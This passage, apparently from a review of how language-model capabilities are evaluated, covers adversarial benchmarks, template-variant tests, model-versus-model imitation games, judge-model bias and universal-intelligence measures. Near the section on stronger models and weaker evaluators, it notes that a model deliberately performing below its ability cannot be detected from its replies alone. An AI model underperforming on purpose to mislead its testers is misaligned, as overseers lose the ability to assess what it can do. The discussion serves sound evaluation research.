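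They then had GPT-5.5 remove every question in which a sensible person might think the added clause mattered. It kept one that mentioned a discount on orders of 50 or more anchors, which didn't apply to the order in the question. It removed one in which officials reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and counted them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. On the only 117 questions left, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

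Ambiguous wording therefore probably explains much of the 2024 result, but it is hard to say how much, because a language model chose the 117 questions and may have favoured ones that language models find easy. When Claude Opus did the filtering, it kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, but the drops were again too small to distinguish from zero. The answer of 185 kiwis is also still wrong. A pupil might give it because every number in a school problem usually matters, but most adults would count the small kiwis.

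On school word problems, models now seem to score nearly as well on new versions as on the original questions. The 2026 post treats the ordinary templates as saturated, and a model that gets almost every new version right can't do much better on the originals. The gap was never large for the strongest models, since GPT-4o's drop on ordinary new versions was already negligible in 2024.

It is less clear what has happened outside school mathematics. The models tested in ABench-Physics and BeyondBench are at least a year old, and repeating the tests on current models wouldn't answer the question because neither benchmark isolates the effect of new items. LUCA includes models from 2026, but it has no fixed items to compare with the new ones. The best evidence is indirect and comes from the high scores on hidden puzzles in the 2026 ARC Prize competition.

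### Separating the explanations

Comparing an old score with a new one can't show which explanation is right, but a suitable control can help to separate them.

| Possible cause of a drop | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorized the published items | Write unpublished items of matched difficulty | The model does better only on the published items |
| The new numbers are harder | Match the size of the numbers, or let a program do the arithmetic | The drop shrinks or disappears |
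| The model depends on a particular prompt format | Test both sets of items with several formats | The drop disappears in some formats while scores on the originals hold up |
| Noise | Use more original questions, allow for shared templates, and correct for the number of models tested | The drop doesn't recur with other templates |
| The new items have a stricter marking rule | Mark both sets by the same rule | The drop shrinks or disappears |
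| The new tasks are longer or of a different kind | Compare published and new items of the same kind and size | The model does equally well on both |
| The new wording is ambiguous | Give the same questions to people | People often give the same "wrong" answers |

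## Evaluators that adapt to the model they test

Random draws from a task family estimate a model's average accuracy well, but they are slow to reveal a weakness that affects few items. Suppose a model adds any two numbers from 0 to 99 correctly unless both end in 9. It fails on 100 of the 10,000 sums, so its accuracy is 99%. A test of 20 random sums will contain none of these failures 82% of the time. If it contains one, the tester will probably record a score of 95% and learn nothing about the cause.

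An evaluator that chooses each question based on earlier answers can use one mistake to find others like it. Suppose the model gets 29 + 59 wrong. The evaluator changes one number at a time and finds that the model gets 29 + 58 and 28 + 59 right, but 39 + 59 and 29 + 69 wrong. It can then ask only sums in which both numbers end in 9, and the model will fail every time. The distinction between this model and real addition is 0.01 for an evaluator that asks one random sum, and 1 for an evaluator that asks one of these sums.

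The evaluator still has to find the first mistake, and knowing where addition tends to go wrong helps. An evaluator who suspected the last digits could try one sum for each of the 55 possible pairs of last digits. This is certain to expose the fault, while 55 random sums would miss it more often than not.

The definition of pseudorandomness allows a test designed for one particular generator, which suggests that an evaluator could adapt to the model it tests. Saarinen's comparison of two bytes 16 blocks apart would be useless against most sources, but it was decisive against the generator it was designed for. Murty and colleagues likewise want an evaluator that targets both a capability and a specific model. It learns about the capability from samples and about the model from the model's replies to earlier questions.

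### People who try to fool a model

In adversarial evaluation, the evaluator looks for questions that a reference model gets wrong. Murty and colleagues describe a simple version in which the evaluator starts with examples of the capability, discards those the reference model answers correctly, and uses the rest as a test. People can also rewrite a question until the reference model fails. The difficulty of the test depends on the number of starting examples and the quality of the reference model. The reference model need not be the model being evaluated.

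*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a web platform for collecting such questions. A person writes an item that the target model gets wrong, and other people check that the intended answer is right. Developers can then train a better model on these items, and the next round begins. The platform started with four tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging whether a text is positive or negative, detecting hate speech, and natural language inference (deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither).

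The inference task built on an earlier collection, Adversarial NLI. Models that scored over 90% on the standard datasets scored no higher than 50% on the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI. Kiela and colleagues collected failures because they thought a model's worst-case performance mattered more than its average performance in critical systems. They also proposed measuring progress by how often people fool a model.

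*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) collected 20 rounds of 550 new statements each. Workers fooled the model less often over time when researchers kept updating it, but their success rate stayed about the same when the model didn't change. The decline was therefore probably due to better models rather than tired workers. The code page for Facebook Research's *dynabench* now directs visitors to MLCommons, an industry consortium that formed a working group to develop the platform.

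### How far repeated rounds can go

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether models would keep improving if this cycle continued. In their mathematical version, developers train a model with an error rate of at most *ε* on the current data. Annotators then find all its mistakes on the population of interest. The next round's data gives equal weight to the original data and to each set of mistakes found so far. At the end, all the models vote on each answer.

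With *ε* = 5% and a population of 10,000 questions, the first model gets up to 500 wrong. Those mistakes make up half of the second model's data. Even if all the second model's errors fall in that half, it repeats at most 10% of the first model's mistakes, or 50. The third model's data includes the mistakes of both. Adding up the possible overlaps gives at most 150 questions that two or more of the three models get wrong, so the majority vote has an error of at most 1.5%. In general, three rounds reduce the error from about *ε* to about *ε*², provided the original data resembles the population.

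More rounds may not help, because each set of mistakes gets less weight as the number of sets grows. If the data has 20 equally weighted parts, a new model could get one part entirely wrong, including mistakes that earlier models had learned to avoid, and still meet its 5% limit. Shirali and colleagues prove that for some problems the error never falls below *ε*²/8, or about 3 questions in 10,000 when the limit *ε* is 5%. They also simulated the process 100 times on labelled photographs and 50 times on an inference dataset. In both, the average error levelled off above zero, although a perfect score was possible.

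A more elaborate design reduces the error to about *ε*³. It runs nine rounds of annotation in three groups of three, takes a vote within each group, and then takes a vote between the groups. The organizers can't run the groups at the same time because each group starts from the mistakes of the previous ones.

These results concern training better models, and they assume annotators who find every mistake. A further result, which also matters for testing, is that items with random labels come to make up a substantial part of the data when their share of all items is larger than *ε*. No model can learn these labels, so annotators keep finding "mistakes" there.

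The same thing can happen in a single round. If a benchmark of 1,000 items has 50 wrong answers in its key, and a reference model solves 95% of the other 950, a tester who keeps only the items marked wrong will have about 48 real failures and as many as 50 faulty items. Other people therefore have to check the answers, as they do on Dynabench.

### Searching a template for its hardest variants

A computer can also search for failures, and a template makes this easier because it supplies the right answer to every variant. Logic-preserving difficulty scaling (LPDS), a method of this kind from Mondorf and colleagues, changes the names, objects and numbers in a problem but not the steps of the solution.

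The search needs a measure of how much trouble a variant gives the model. Mondorf and colleagues compare the model's response with up to 200 of its correct responses to other variants of the same template. They make the comparison in the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. Let *H* be the average hidden state over the response, *μ* the mean of these averages for the correct responses, and *Σ* their covariance matrix, which records how they usually vary. The score is

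(*H* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*H* − *μ*).

A high score means the response is far from the model's usual correct responses. For Llama 3.1 8B on the GSM-Symbolic templates, a wrong response scored higher than a correct one from the same template about 80% of the time. Perplexity, a common measure of how surprising a text is to the model, did no better than guessing.

The search then repeats these steps 15 times:

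1. Take each variant in the current list and change one slot at a time, such as the name or one of the numbers. Add some random variants, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
2. Score all the new variants cheaply, using only the text of the question.
3. For each variant in the current list, choose 16 new ones. About ten are those with the highest cheap scores, and the rest are random.
4. Run the model on the chosen variants and calculate the full score from its responses.
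5. Keep the 16 highest-scoring variants found so far as the next list.

This examines up to 3,840 variants of each template. After six repetitions, Llama 3.1 8B typically got every variant in the current list wrong.

The researchers tested seven open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families, all of which are now old. They compared each model's accuracy on the original GSM8K problems with its accuracy on the variants tried during the search and on an equal number of random variants. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy dropped by 17.6% under the search and 9.7% under random sampling. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the drops were 9.0% and 2.2%. The drop under the search was at most five times as large as the drop under random sampling. Llama 3.1 70B had the smallest drop under the search, at 2.3%.

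These drops depend on both the model and the search. They are averages over all the variants the search examined, including easy ones, so they are not worst-case figures. They also change with the search's settings. When the researchers raised the share of random variants in the first step from 20% to 60%, Qwen 2.5 32B's error rate fell from 14.5% to 10.6%.

Mondorf and colleagues take the drops as a sign that models rely on superficial cues, and perhaps on contaminated data. But because the search can change the numbers, it can also make the arithmetic harder. Responses with middling scores typically contained small arithmetic errors, while those with high scores were often badly wrong. The search therefore found real weaknesses but did not show that memorization caused them.

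The failures the evaluator found were useful for training. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the highest-scoring third of the variants it had failed raised its accuracy on held-out variants from 69.3% to 83.0%. Training it on the lowest-scoring third raised its accuracy only to 72.9%.

LPDS needs more access to the model than the evaluators in the 2023 paper, which use only its replies. A simpler score, based on how many words and numbers differ between the response and the nearest correct one, predicted failures almost as well on GSM-Symbolic. An outsider could use this simpler score, but would also have to replace the score that uses the model's internal representation of the question.

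### One model against a copy of itself

Templates limit the evaluator to questions that someone has already solved. In the Generalized Turing Test, which Mitropolsky and colleagues introduced in 2026, the evaluator is a language model that can ask anything. It doesn't need an answer key, because its task is to decide whether it is talking to a copy of itself.

Call the evaluator *B* and the model under test *A*. With probability 1/2, *B* talks to another copy of *B*. Otherwise it talks to *A*, which has instructions to imitate *B*. After as many questions as it likes, *B* says which it thinks it was. *A* passes, written *A* ≥ *B*, if

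Pr[*B* is right] ≤ 1/2 + *ε*.

In this test, the real capability is the behaviour of another Claude. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the evaluator, it recognized its own copy in 39 of 40 games and caught Gemini 3.1 Pro imitating it in 22 of 40. It was right about 76% of the time, so Gemini passes only if *ε* is at least 0.26. Claude accepted its own copy 97.5% of the time and Gemini 45% of the time, and the difference between these rates, 0.52, is what the 2023 paper calls the distinction. It is twice the minimum *ε*.

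Even if *A* can imitate *B* and *B* can imitate *C*, *A* may not be able to imitate *C*, because the evaluator changes. *B* evaluates *A*'s imitation of *B*, but *C* evaluates both imitations of *C* and may detect something *B* doesn't. Imitation is therefore not guaranteed to be transitive, and without transitivity the test can't put models in a consistent order.

Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that transitivity holds under some demanding conditions. When *B* is the evaluator, it must, with probability at least *ζ* (zeta), ask the other party to imitate *C* and then question it just as *B* would when imitating *C* as an evaluator. *B*'s questions and verdicts must be within *γ* (gamma) of *C*'s own. *A* must also imitate *C* at least as well when told to do so directly as when told to imitate *B* imitating *C*, except with probability *δ*. In its other games, *B* must do no worse than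 guessing. If *A* passes against *B* with tolerance *α*, and *B* passes against *C* with tolerance *β*, then *A* passes against *C* with tolerance

*ε* = *α*/*ζ* + *β* + *γ* + *δ*.

If all four of these errors are 0.01 and *B* starts the inner game half the time, *ε* is 0.05. If *B* starts it one time in ten, *ε* is 0.13. The researchers don't claim that current language models meet the conditions. Transitivity is much easier to get if one fixed evaluator judges every imitation. If that evaluator asks the same questions whichever model is the target, the tolerances roughly add.

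### Nine models in 2,160 games

The researchers tried the test on nine models that were prominent in April 2026. They ran 25 or 40 games in each direction for every pair, and also had each model judge copies of itself. The table gives each model's probability of fooling a random opponent, its probability of judging correctly against one, and the average of the two. A judge that guessed would be right with probability 0.5. The last column gives each model's rank among the nine on an independent index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

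| Model | Fooling | Judging | Overall | Rank on index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.727 | 0.810 | 0.769 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.721 | 0.772 | 0.747 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.907 | 0.550 | 0.729 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.708 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.745 | 0.568 | 0.656 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.565 | 0.578 | 0.571 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 0.495 | 0.448 | 0.471 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.454 | 8 |
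| Ministral 8B | 0.380 | 0.510 | 0.445 | 9 |

The overall ranking matches the index except for two swaps between neighbours, a rank correlation of 0.97, even though the test has no prepared questions or answers.

Results for single pairs are much less orderly. With *ε* set to 0, when *A* passed against *B* and *B* passed against *C*, *A* passed against *C* just under 60% of the time. Some of the exceptions may be noise. With 25 games on each side, the standard error of an advantage can be as large as 0.07, so chance can easily turn a close pass into a fail, or the reverse.

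GPT-5.4 also shows that an imitator can pass because the evaluator is poor. It rejected Claude Opus 4.6's imitation in 39 of 40 games, but it accepted its own copy in only 7 of 39. It answered "different" almost regardless of which model it was talking to, so it was right only about 58% of the time.

### Does good imitation show ability?

One objection to the Generalized Turing Test is that a model might recognize another by its manner. The researchers sorted the evaluators' questions into categories, both in these games and in 945 others where the imitator could first question a copy of its target. Of the 2,817 games with a question that fitted a category, 88.5% included a question about identity, style or similar giveaways. About 63% included one about mathematics, science, logic, facts or other substance, but only 7% relied on substance alone.

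They then repeated some pairings and told the evaluator to ignore style and identity and to ask at least one substantive question. Most results changed little, but Claude Opus 4.6 caught Gemini in only 1 of 25 games, down from 22 of 40, and Qwen3 in 7 of 25, down from 24 of 25. When the researchers also told it to ask the hardest questions it could check, these figures rose to 5 and 15. Claude had apparently relied heavily on style to catch both models, even though harder questions should have exposed Qwen3, which is much weaker.

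Mitropolsky and colleagues give an extreme example of an imitator failing for a reason unrelated to its ability. If every copy of *B* knows a secret password, *B* can ask for it, and no outsider will pass, however capable. Letting the imitator question a copy of *B* beforehand solves this case, because the imitator can ask for the password too.

A pass is also weaker evidence than it sounds. GPT-5.4 fooled Claude Opus 4.6 in all 40 games, while Claude accepted a copy of itself in 39. So Claude didn't find a question that separated the two models, perhaps because it never asked about the things it does better than GPT-5.4.

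The agreement with the index is the best reply to the objection, since there is no obvious reason a test of manner alone would rank models by ability. But the nine models range from small to very large, and larger models do better at almost everything, probably including acting. The researchers say the agreement doesn't establish that the test measures general intelligence. A more informative experiment would compare models of similar overall ability but different strengths.

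### Comparing models that faced different questions

When each model gets questions designed to defeat it, a lower score may mean that the model is weaker or that the search for hard questions was more successful. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this problem with 18 models and four datasets. They used each model in turn as the adversary, removed the items that simple classifiers could answer from that model's internal representations, and tested all 18 models on the remaining items.

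Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for almost every model. On one inference dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. Guessing gives about 33%. The models' ranking also depended on the adversary. Models dropped several places when the adversary came from the same pretrained model as they did, except for the very weakest, which were already at the bottom. Human annotators had also agreed less often on the items that remained after filtering.

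Some of the instability is unavoidable, because a few items can change the ranking of models that all score near chance. Phang and colleagues still consider adversarial tests usable if researchers evaluate a wide range of models and don't judge a test's difficulty by the adversary's score. A tester can also collect items against several different models and evaluate every model on the same final set, as Dynabench began to do with two kinds of model in its fourth inference round. This spreads the disadvantage across several models but doesn't remove the disputed items.

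With a search like LPDS, a tester could give every model the same budget and report how many questions it took to find a failure. The comparison would be fair only if the search worked equally well on every model, which the tester would have to check.

### How common the failures are

An evaluator that has discovered the fault with numbers ending in 9 can make a model with 99% accuracy fail every question by asking only questions that trigger the fault. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) makes this objection to adversarial items in general, arguing that they may give rare events too much weight and that annotators may concentrate on a few properties of the model they are testing.

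A tester can combine the two kinds of test by searching for a type of failure and then measuring how often it occurs in a random sample. In this case the tester can instead calculate that it makes up 1% of the sums. This rate doesn't predict how the model will do for a shopkeeper, because prices often end in 9. If half of the shop's prices did, the model would get a quarter of its two-item totals wrong. Shirali and colleagues similarly point out that a model with 95% accuracy can still do badly if real cases are concentrated in the remaining 5%. Searching for failures is most useful when the tester doesn't know which cases people will bring.

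### A model that marks its own work

The model itself is often the cheapest evaluator. The third principle of Murty and colleagues is that self-evaluation can't support a claim of intelligence if the tester derives the evaluator directly from the model. In their simplest example, the evaluator accepts a reply if it matches the model's own answer to the same question. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question will pass every time. If its answer to 29 + 59 is 78, the evaluator will mark 78 as correct.

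The lookup table built from 20,000 random sums shows the problem with this. Suppose we turn the table into an evaluator that poses one of its stored sums and accepts only the stored answer. The table and real addition both pass every time, so the distinction is 0, even though the table is missing about 1,350 sums. The evaluator can't test those sums because it is missing them too.

Murty and colleagues would allow a version in which the same learning method runs twice on independent samples, once to produce the model and once to produce the evaluator. A second lookup table, built from another 20,000 examples, has different gaps from the first. When the first table is tested on sums stored in the second, it has no answer 13.5% of the time, so the distinction rises from 0 to 0.135.

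Independent samples don't help with mistakes that the learning method makes every time. Suppose a method's models never carry from the units column, so they all give 123 for 47 + 86 instead of 133. An evaluator from a second run would accept every answer the first model gave, so a tester who looked only at the model's pass rate would see 100%. The evaluator would accept real addition only on the 55% of sums that need no carrying from the units column. The distinction is therefore 0.45, in the imitation's favour, and the fault does show up under the definition. But measuring the distinction means running the evaluator on real addition, which requires the correct answers that self-evaluation was supposed to make unnecessary.

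The definition requires new training runs, which outsiders can rarely arrange for a large model. In practice, they use another trained model as the judge, and its mistakes may not be independent of the tested model's either. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, cites a 2025 finding by Goel and colleagues that a judge model gives higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble its own. Mahran also cites Yang and colleagues (2026), who found that replacing the judge can change a benchmark score even when the answers stay the same.

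Models may also favour text they recognize as their own, as Mitropolsky and colleagues note, citing Panickssery and colleagues (2024). In Mitropolsky and colleagues' games, recognition seemed to vary widely between models, since Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always accepted its copy and GPT-5.4 rarely did. Hiding the author's identity might reduce this favouritism, but it wouldn't help with shared mistakes, because a judge that makes the same mistake will accept the wrong answer from any author.

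Using a related model to help write a test doesn't always distort the result. In the 2026 repeat of GSM-Symbolic, Claude Opus 4.6 answered questions containing distracting clauses it had written. But GPT-4o, from a different company, did just as well on the final questions, so having written the clauses probably doesn't explain Claude's result.

Murty and colleagues accept that self-evaluation has other uses, such as helping human reviewers or making a model more honest. Asking a model to do the same sum twice can reveal an error, since two different answers can't both be right, but matching answers may both be wrong.

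### When the model is stronger than its evaluator

Mahran studies what an evaluator can establish when it can't detect every difference that matters. An evaluator that reads only the last digit of an answer can't tell 123 from 133, so it accepts either for 47 + 86. With this evaluator, the model that never carries will pass every addition question, and so will a model that adds perfectly. Passing shows only that a model gets last digits right, no matter how many questions it answers.

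In general, a model that can make every distinction the evaluator makes can tell things apart well enough to pass any test the evaluator can grade, provided every question has an acceptable reply. A model that confuses two things the evaluator can tell apart may fail once the evaluator asks about both, and Mahran describes a test that it must fail. Passing can therefore set a lower limit on what a model can distinguish, but never an upper limit. The proofs assume that a model keeps no memory between questions. They also concern the ability to tell things apart, which is necessary for a skill but not sufficient.

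The games between language models fit this account. In a small follow-up, Mitropolsky and colleagues limited the number of questions. When Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Claude Opus 4.6, Claude was right 40% of the time after one question and 90% after three or more. When Gemini imitated Ministral 8B, it fooled the small model nearly every time, however many questions Ministral asked.

An evaluator can be weaker than the model overall and still detect the mistakes that matter. For example, a simple program can check the factors of a huge number even if it couldn't find them. Several weak evaluators can also catch mistakes that one alone would miss. If a model answers 123 for 47 + 86, which is 133, an evaluator that checks only the last digit accepts the answer, but one that checks only the tens digit rejects it. The first evaluator in turn catches mistakes in the last digit that the second misses.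 A third that also checked only the last digit would catch no additional mistakes.

Adapting the evaluator to the model does not help if the model deliberately performs below its ability. Mahran shows that when a strong model imitates a weaker one exactly, no evaluator that sees only its replies can detect the imitation, however capable the evaluator is. A tester who concludes from failed questions that a model lacks an ability is therefore assuming that the model tried to answer correctly.

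## From passing a task family to general ability

Suppose a tester draws new items at random from a large task family, and a model gets nearly all of them right. The best-supported conclusion is that the model isn't looking up the answers in a stored table.

Suppose the family has 10¹⁵ items and each answer is one of 1,024 possibilities. Each answer takes ten bits to record, so a table of all of them would need 10¹⁶ bits. A model with a trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits of space if each parameter takes 16 bits. Even if the table filled all of that space, it would hold only 0.16% of the answers, and guessing the rest would bring the model's score on random draws to about 0.26%. If the answers followed no pattern, no way of encoding them in that space would get even 1% right. A model that scores 92% must therefore be using some regularity in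 the family.

This works only if a table of the family's answers is too large for the model to store. The pencil template yields 7.2 million texts, but its answers depend on just 36,000 combinations of numbers. At ten bits an answer, a table for those combinations takes about 360,000 bits, and even one for the 37 billion Tower of Hanoi puzzles in BeyondBench would fill only about 2% of a trillion-parameter model. The draws also have to be random, since a model can easily store any list the tester has published.

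### A table too big to build

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a stored table of sensible replies for every possible conversation up to a fixed length. The machine would pass Turing's test, but we would not want to call it intelligent. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, point out that this objection applies to any test that considers only outward behaviour, as most intelligence tests do. They mention Dowe's proposal to also require that the machine hold its knowledge in compressed form.

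In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) calculates how large Block's machine would have to be. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 words. Storing a 100-word reply to each would take about 10⁴⁰³ bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰).

Stuart Shieber used this kind of limit to defend Turing's test in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He accepts that a table could pass in principle but argues that one large enough could not exist, so a pass is good evidence that the machine uses something more compact. A large random task family supports the same argument with smaller numbers, and the tester can check the answers without relying on a judge's impression.

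### Rules that work only inside the family

A more compact method may still not be the one the tester hoped to find. The short program that ignores the story would solve every version of the pencil problem even if the generator drew numbers from a range wide enough to give 10¹⁵ items. But it would fail on any problem in which Maria buys more pencils instead of giving some away.

Choi describes a subtler case in which a circuit adds numbers up to a fixed width. A 64-bit adder can handle about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different sums, far too many for a table, but it fails when a number needs a 65th bit. Choi says that such a circuit computes addition without knowing addition, because wider numbers require more hardware, whereas the written rules for carrying cover numbers of any length. The circuit and the rules give identical answers within 64 bits, so a test can distinguish them only if it includes a sum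 that exceeds that width.

A high score on a large random family therefore shows that the model has some procedure that works across the family, but not how far beyond the family that procedure works.

### Averaging over every possible task

Averaging a learner's score over every possible task would not measure general ability, because every learner would get the same average.

Suppose each task is a sequence of three bits, and the learner sees the first two and predicts the third. A learner that expects patterns to continue will predict 1 after 11, so it gets 111 right and 110 wrong. A learner that expects patterns to break does the opposite. Over all eight sequences, each of them gets four right, and so does a learner that always predicts 0. The result is the same for longer sequences, because giving every sequence equal weight is the same as testing the learners on fair coin flips, which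 nobody can predict. Mathematicians call results of this kind "no free lunch" theorems. One learner can beat another on average only if the average gives some tasks more weight than others.

Legg and Hutter's answer is to favour simple tasks. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) sets out their full definition, in which an agent acts in an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. In one of the paper's examples, the agent repeatedly guesses how many heads two coins will show. "One" is the best guess if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an agent that keeps count can do better.

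Let *V*(*π*, *μ*) be the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*, on a scale where the most any environment can pay is 1. Let *K*(*μ*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, which is its Kolmogorov complexity. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum covers every environment that a computer program can produce. Each extra bit in the shortest program halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits has about a millionth.

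Simplicity is favoured here because ordinary intelligence tests favour it too. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for *k* = 5. The tester marks 10 as correct only because the rule behind it is simpler.

This definition distinguishes doing well on one task family from having a general ability. A chess computer like IBM's Deep Blue has very low intelligence under it, because it does superbly in one environment with a tiny weight and badly in nearly all the others. A basic program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards scores higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

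### From a definition to a test

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so universal intelligence is a definition and not a test. Researchers have turned the idea into practical tests in two ways.

The C-test, which Legg and Hutter credit to Hernández, consists of sequence problems like those in IQ tests. It replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a measure by Leonid Levin that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a complexity of 30. Because this measure is computable, the test's makers can grade each question by the complexity of its pattern and check that one explanation is much simpler than the rest. People have taken the test, and Legg and Hutter call the results intuitively reasonable. They object that test-takers only watch and predict, whereas success in the world depends on choosing actions that change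 what happens next.

The Algorithmic IQ test of *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) lets the agent act in environments that are random programs in BF, a tiny programming language. The test puts the agent's action on the program's input tape and runs the program. The first symbol of the output is the reward, from −100 to +100, and the second is the observation. The test discards programs that ignore their input or produce no output, and about 90% of the rest finish within the time limit. Each environment has a randomly set bit, which ensures that an agent acting at random scores zero on average.

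Drawing programs at random produces the weighting. If each symbol in a program is equally likely to be any of ten, each additional symbol makes a particular program ten times less likely, so short programs dominate the sample. The Algorithmic IQ test is thus a task generator whose family includes, in principle, everything a computer can do.

One objection to universal intelligence is that an environment's weight falls too fast as its complexity rises. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the environments at or below 100 bits. An agent could fail in nearly every environment and still rank highly. Complexity also doesn't track difficulty. *Universal Intelligence* itself describes a complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

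### Which programming language?

A more damaging objection is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. *Universal Intelligence* argues that changing the language adds at most a constant to any program's length, the length of a translator, and that this constant is small for reasonable languages. Such a constant is fairly harmless in prediction because it changes the number of mistakes by only a fixed amount, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains. But in a measure that halves a weight for each extra bit of program length, a 20-bit constant can change the weight by a factor of about a million.

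Suppose a chess enthusiast designs a language in which the one-bit program 1 produces the game of chess, and every other program must begin with ten zeros. The language can still express anything, but chess has a weight of 1/2 and all other environments together have at most 1/1,024. An agent's score is almost exactly half its success at chess, so Deep Blue is near the top. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states the general result that a suitable language can make any single environment determine an agent's score to within any chosen margin. Hutter, a co-author of the definition, later concluded with Leike in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

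The enthusiast's language is contrived, and researchers have tried to exclude such languages. One could choose the universal machine with the fewest internal states, for example, or insist on a language with a short translation into some standard one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* objects that the second approach just moves the choice to the standard language.

*Universal Intelligence* argues against defining a concept by the tests for it. If we defined randomness by a particular set of tests, someone could build a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. The paper favors defining the ideal and accepting that every test falls short of it. Murty and colleagues do the opposite and define capability relative to an evaluator. But the ideal in *Universal Intelligence* is also relative, because it depends on a reference language and there is no agreed way to choose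 one.

A tester can still name the language and report the score, just as Murty and colleagues ask people to name the evaluator. The score then measures how well an agent does in worlds that short BF programs produce. Whether it also predicts how well the agent prepares tax returns is a separate question. Averaging over a library of generators has the same problem. If the library has thirty algebra generators and three about language, the average mostly measures algebra.

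### When the model has trained on the generator

Developers can also train on the family that the tester uses, and many recent generators are meant for both training and testing.

*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents 125 programs that generate CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. Solving them takes spatial understanding, such as working out how to move a sofa round a corner, and the model has to click and drag on the screen. The researchers took unusual care to keep the training and test puzzles apart, using different seeds, photographs and 3D models for each and throwing out any training puzzle whose layout matched a test puzzle.

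After training on 55,000 worked solutions, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 1.6% to 33.1%, level with the 32.0% scored by Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. But each of the 125 programs had supplied both training and test puzzles. Because the test puzzles used new seeds, the result shows that the small model had not memorized the answers. It doesn't establish that the model could solve a 126th kind of puzzle or that its spatial ability equals Kimi K3's.

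Ding and colleagues tested the trained model on seven outside benchmarks to see whether it had gained wider ability. Its scores rose on all of them, by 6.1 to 19.8 points. On questions about videos of real rooms, it went from 50.5% to 60.4%, although it had trained only on synthetic web puzzles. Some of the gain on other CAPTCHAs may come from practice at clicking and dragging, but that can't explain the gain on videos. Transfer in the other direction was poor, as two models that other developers had trained on ordinary CAPTCHAs solved 1.6% and 3.5% of the TuringSpace puzzles.

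In one experiment with Reasoning Gym, Stojanovski and colleagues trained a small model on a single task family, spelling words backward, and lengthened the words as the model improved. On 500 held-out examples from the same generator, it did better than a model that had seen all lengths from the start. This is useful evidence about how to train a model, but the experiment measured only the ability to spell words backward.

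Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, distinguish leaked test items from "task contamination", in which a model has seen examples of the same task in training. They suggest that someone who has seen three school maths problems may have to reason through the next one, while someone who has seen 10,000 may only need to complete a familiar pattern. By this standard, generating test items from a fresh seed prevents leaks but not task contamination.

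Developers can aim training of this kind at a fixed benchmark without using any of its items. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, wrote generators around the computing and mathematics domains of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long computer tasks. A 27-billion-parameter model trained on their output solved 28% of the benchmark's tasks in those domains at least once in five attempts. This was a 65% improvement and matched GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Searching the model's training data for leaked items would not reveal this preparation. The model also improved on parts of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, so some of what it learned applied beyond Agents' Last Exam. But its score on Agents' Last Exam and GPT-6 Astra's reflect different amounts of preparation for that benchmark.

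### Holding out whole families

A tester who wants evidence of transfer has to keep entire families out of training. For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 problem generators by hand, one for each family, on subjects from sorting and sudoku to integration. They set 50 families aside and drew 50 problems from each as a test. They trained four small models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the remaining families.

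All four models did better on the unseen families as the number of training families grew. A single generator never runs out of problems, so the amount of available data can't explain the improvement. Training on all 400 families also raised one model's average on six outside benchmarks by 3.37 points. More of its original training raised that average by only 0.49 points, despite using over three times as much computing power.

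Problems from one family are related, like variants of one template. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the 2,500 test problems give only about as much information about other families as 98 independent problems would. Zeng and colleagues also chose the 50 test families at random from their own collection, so the test measures how models do on other families that the same people might have written.

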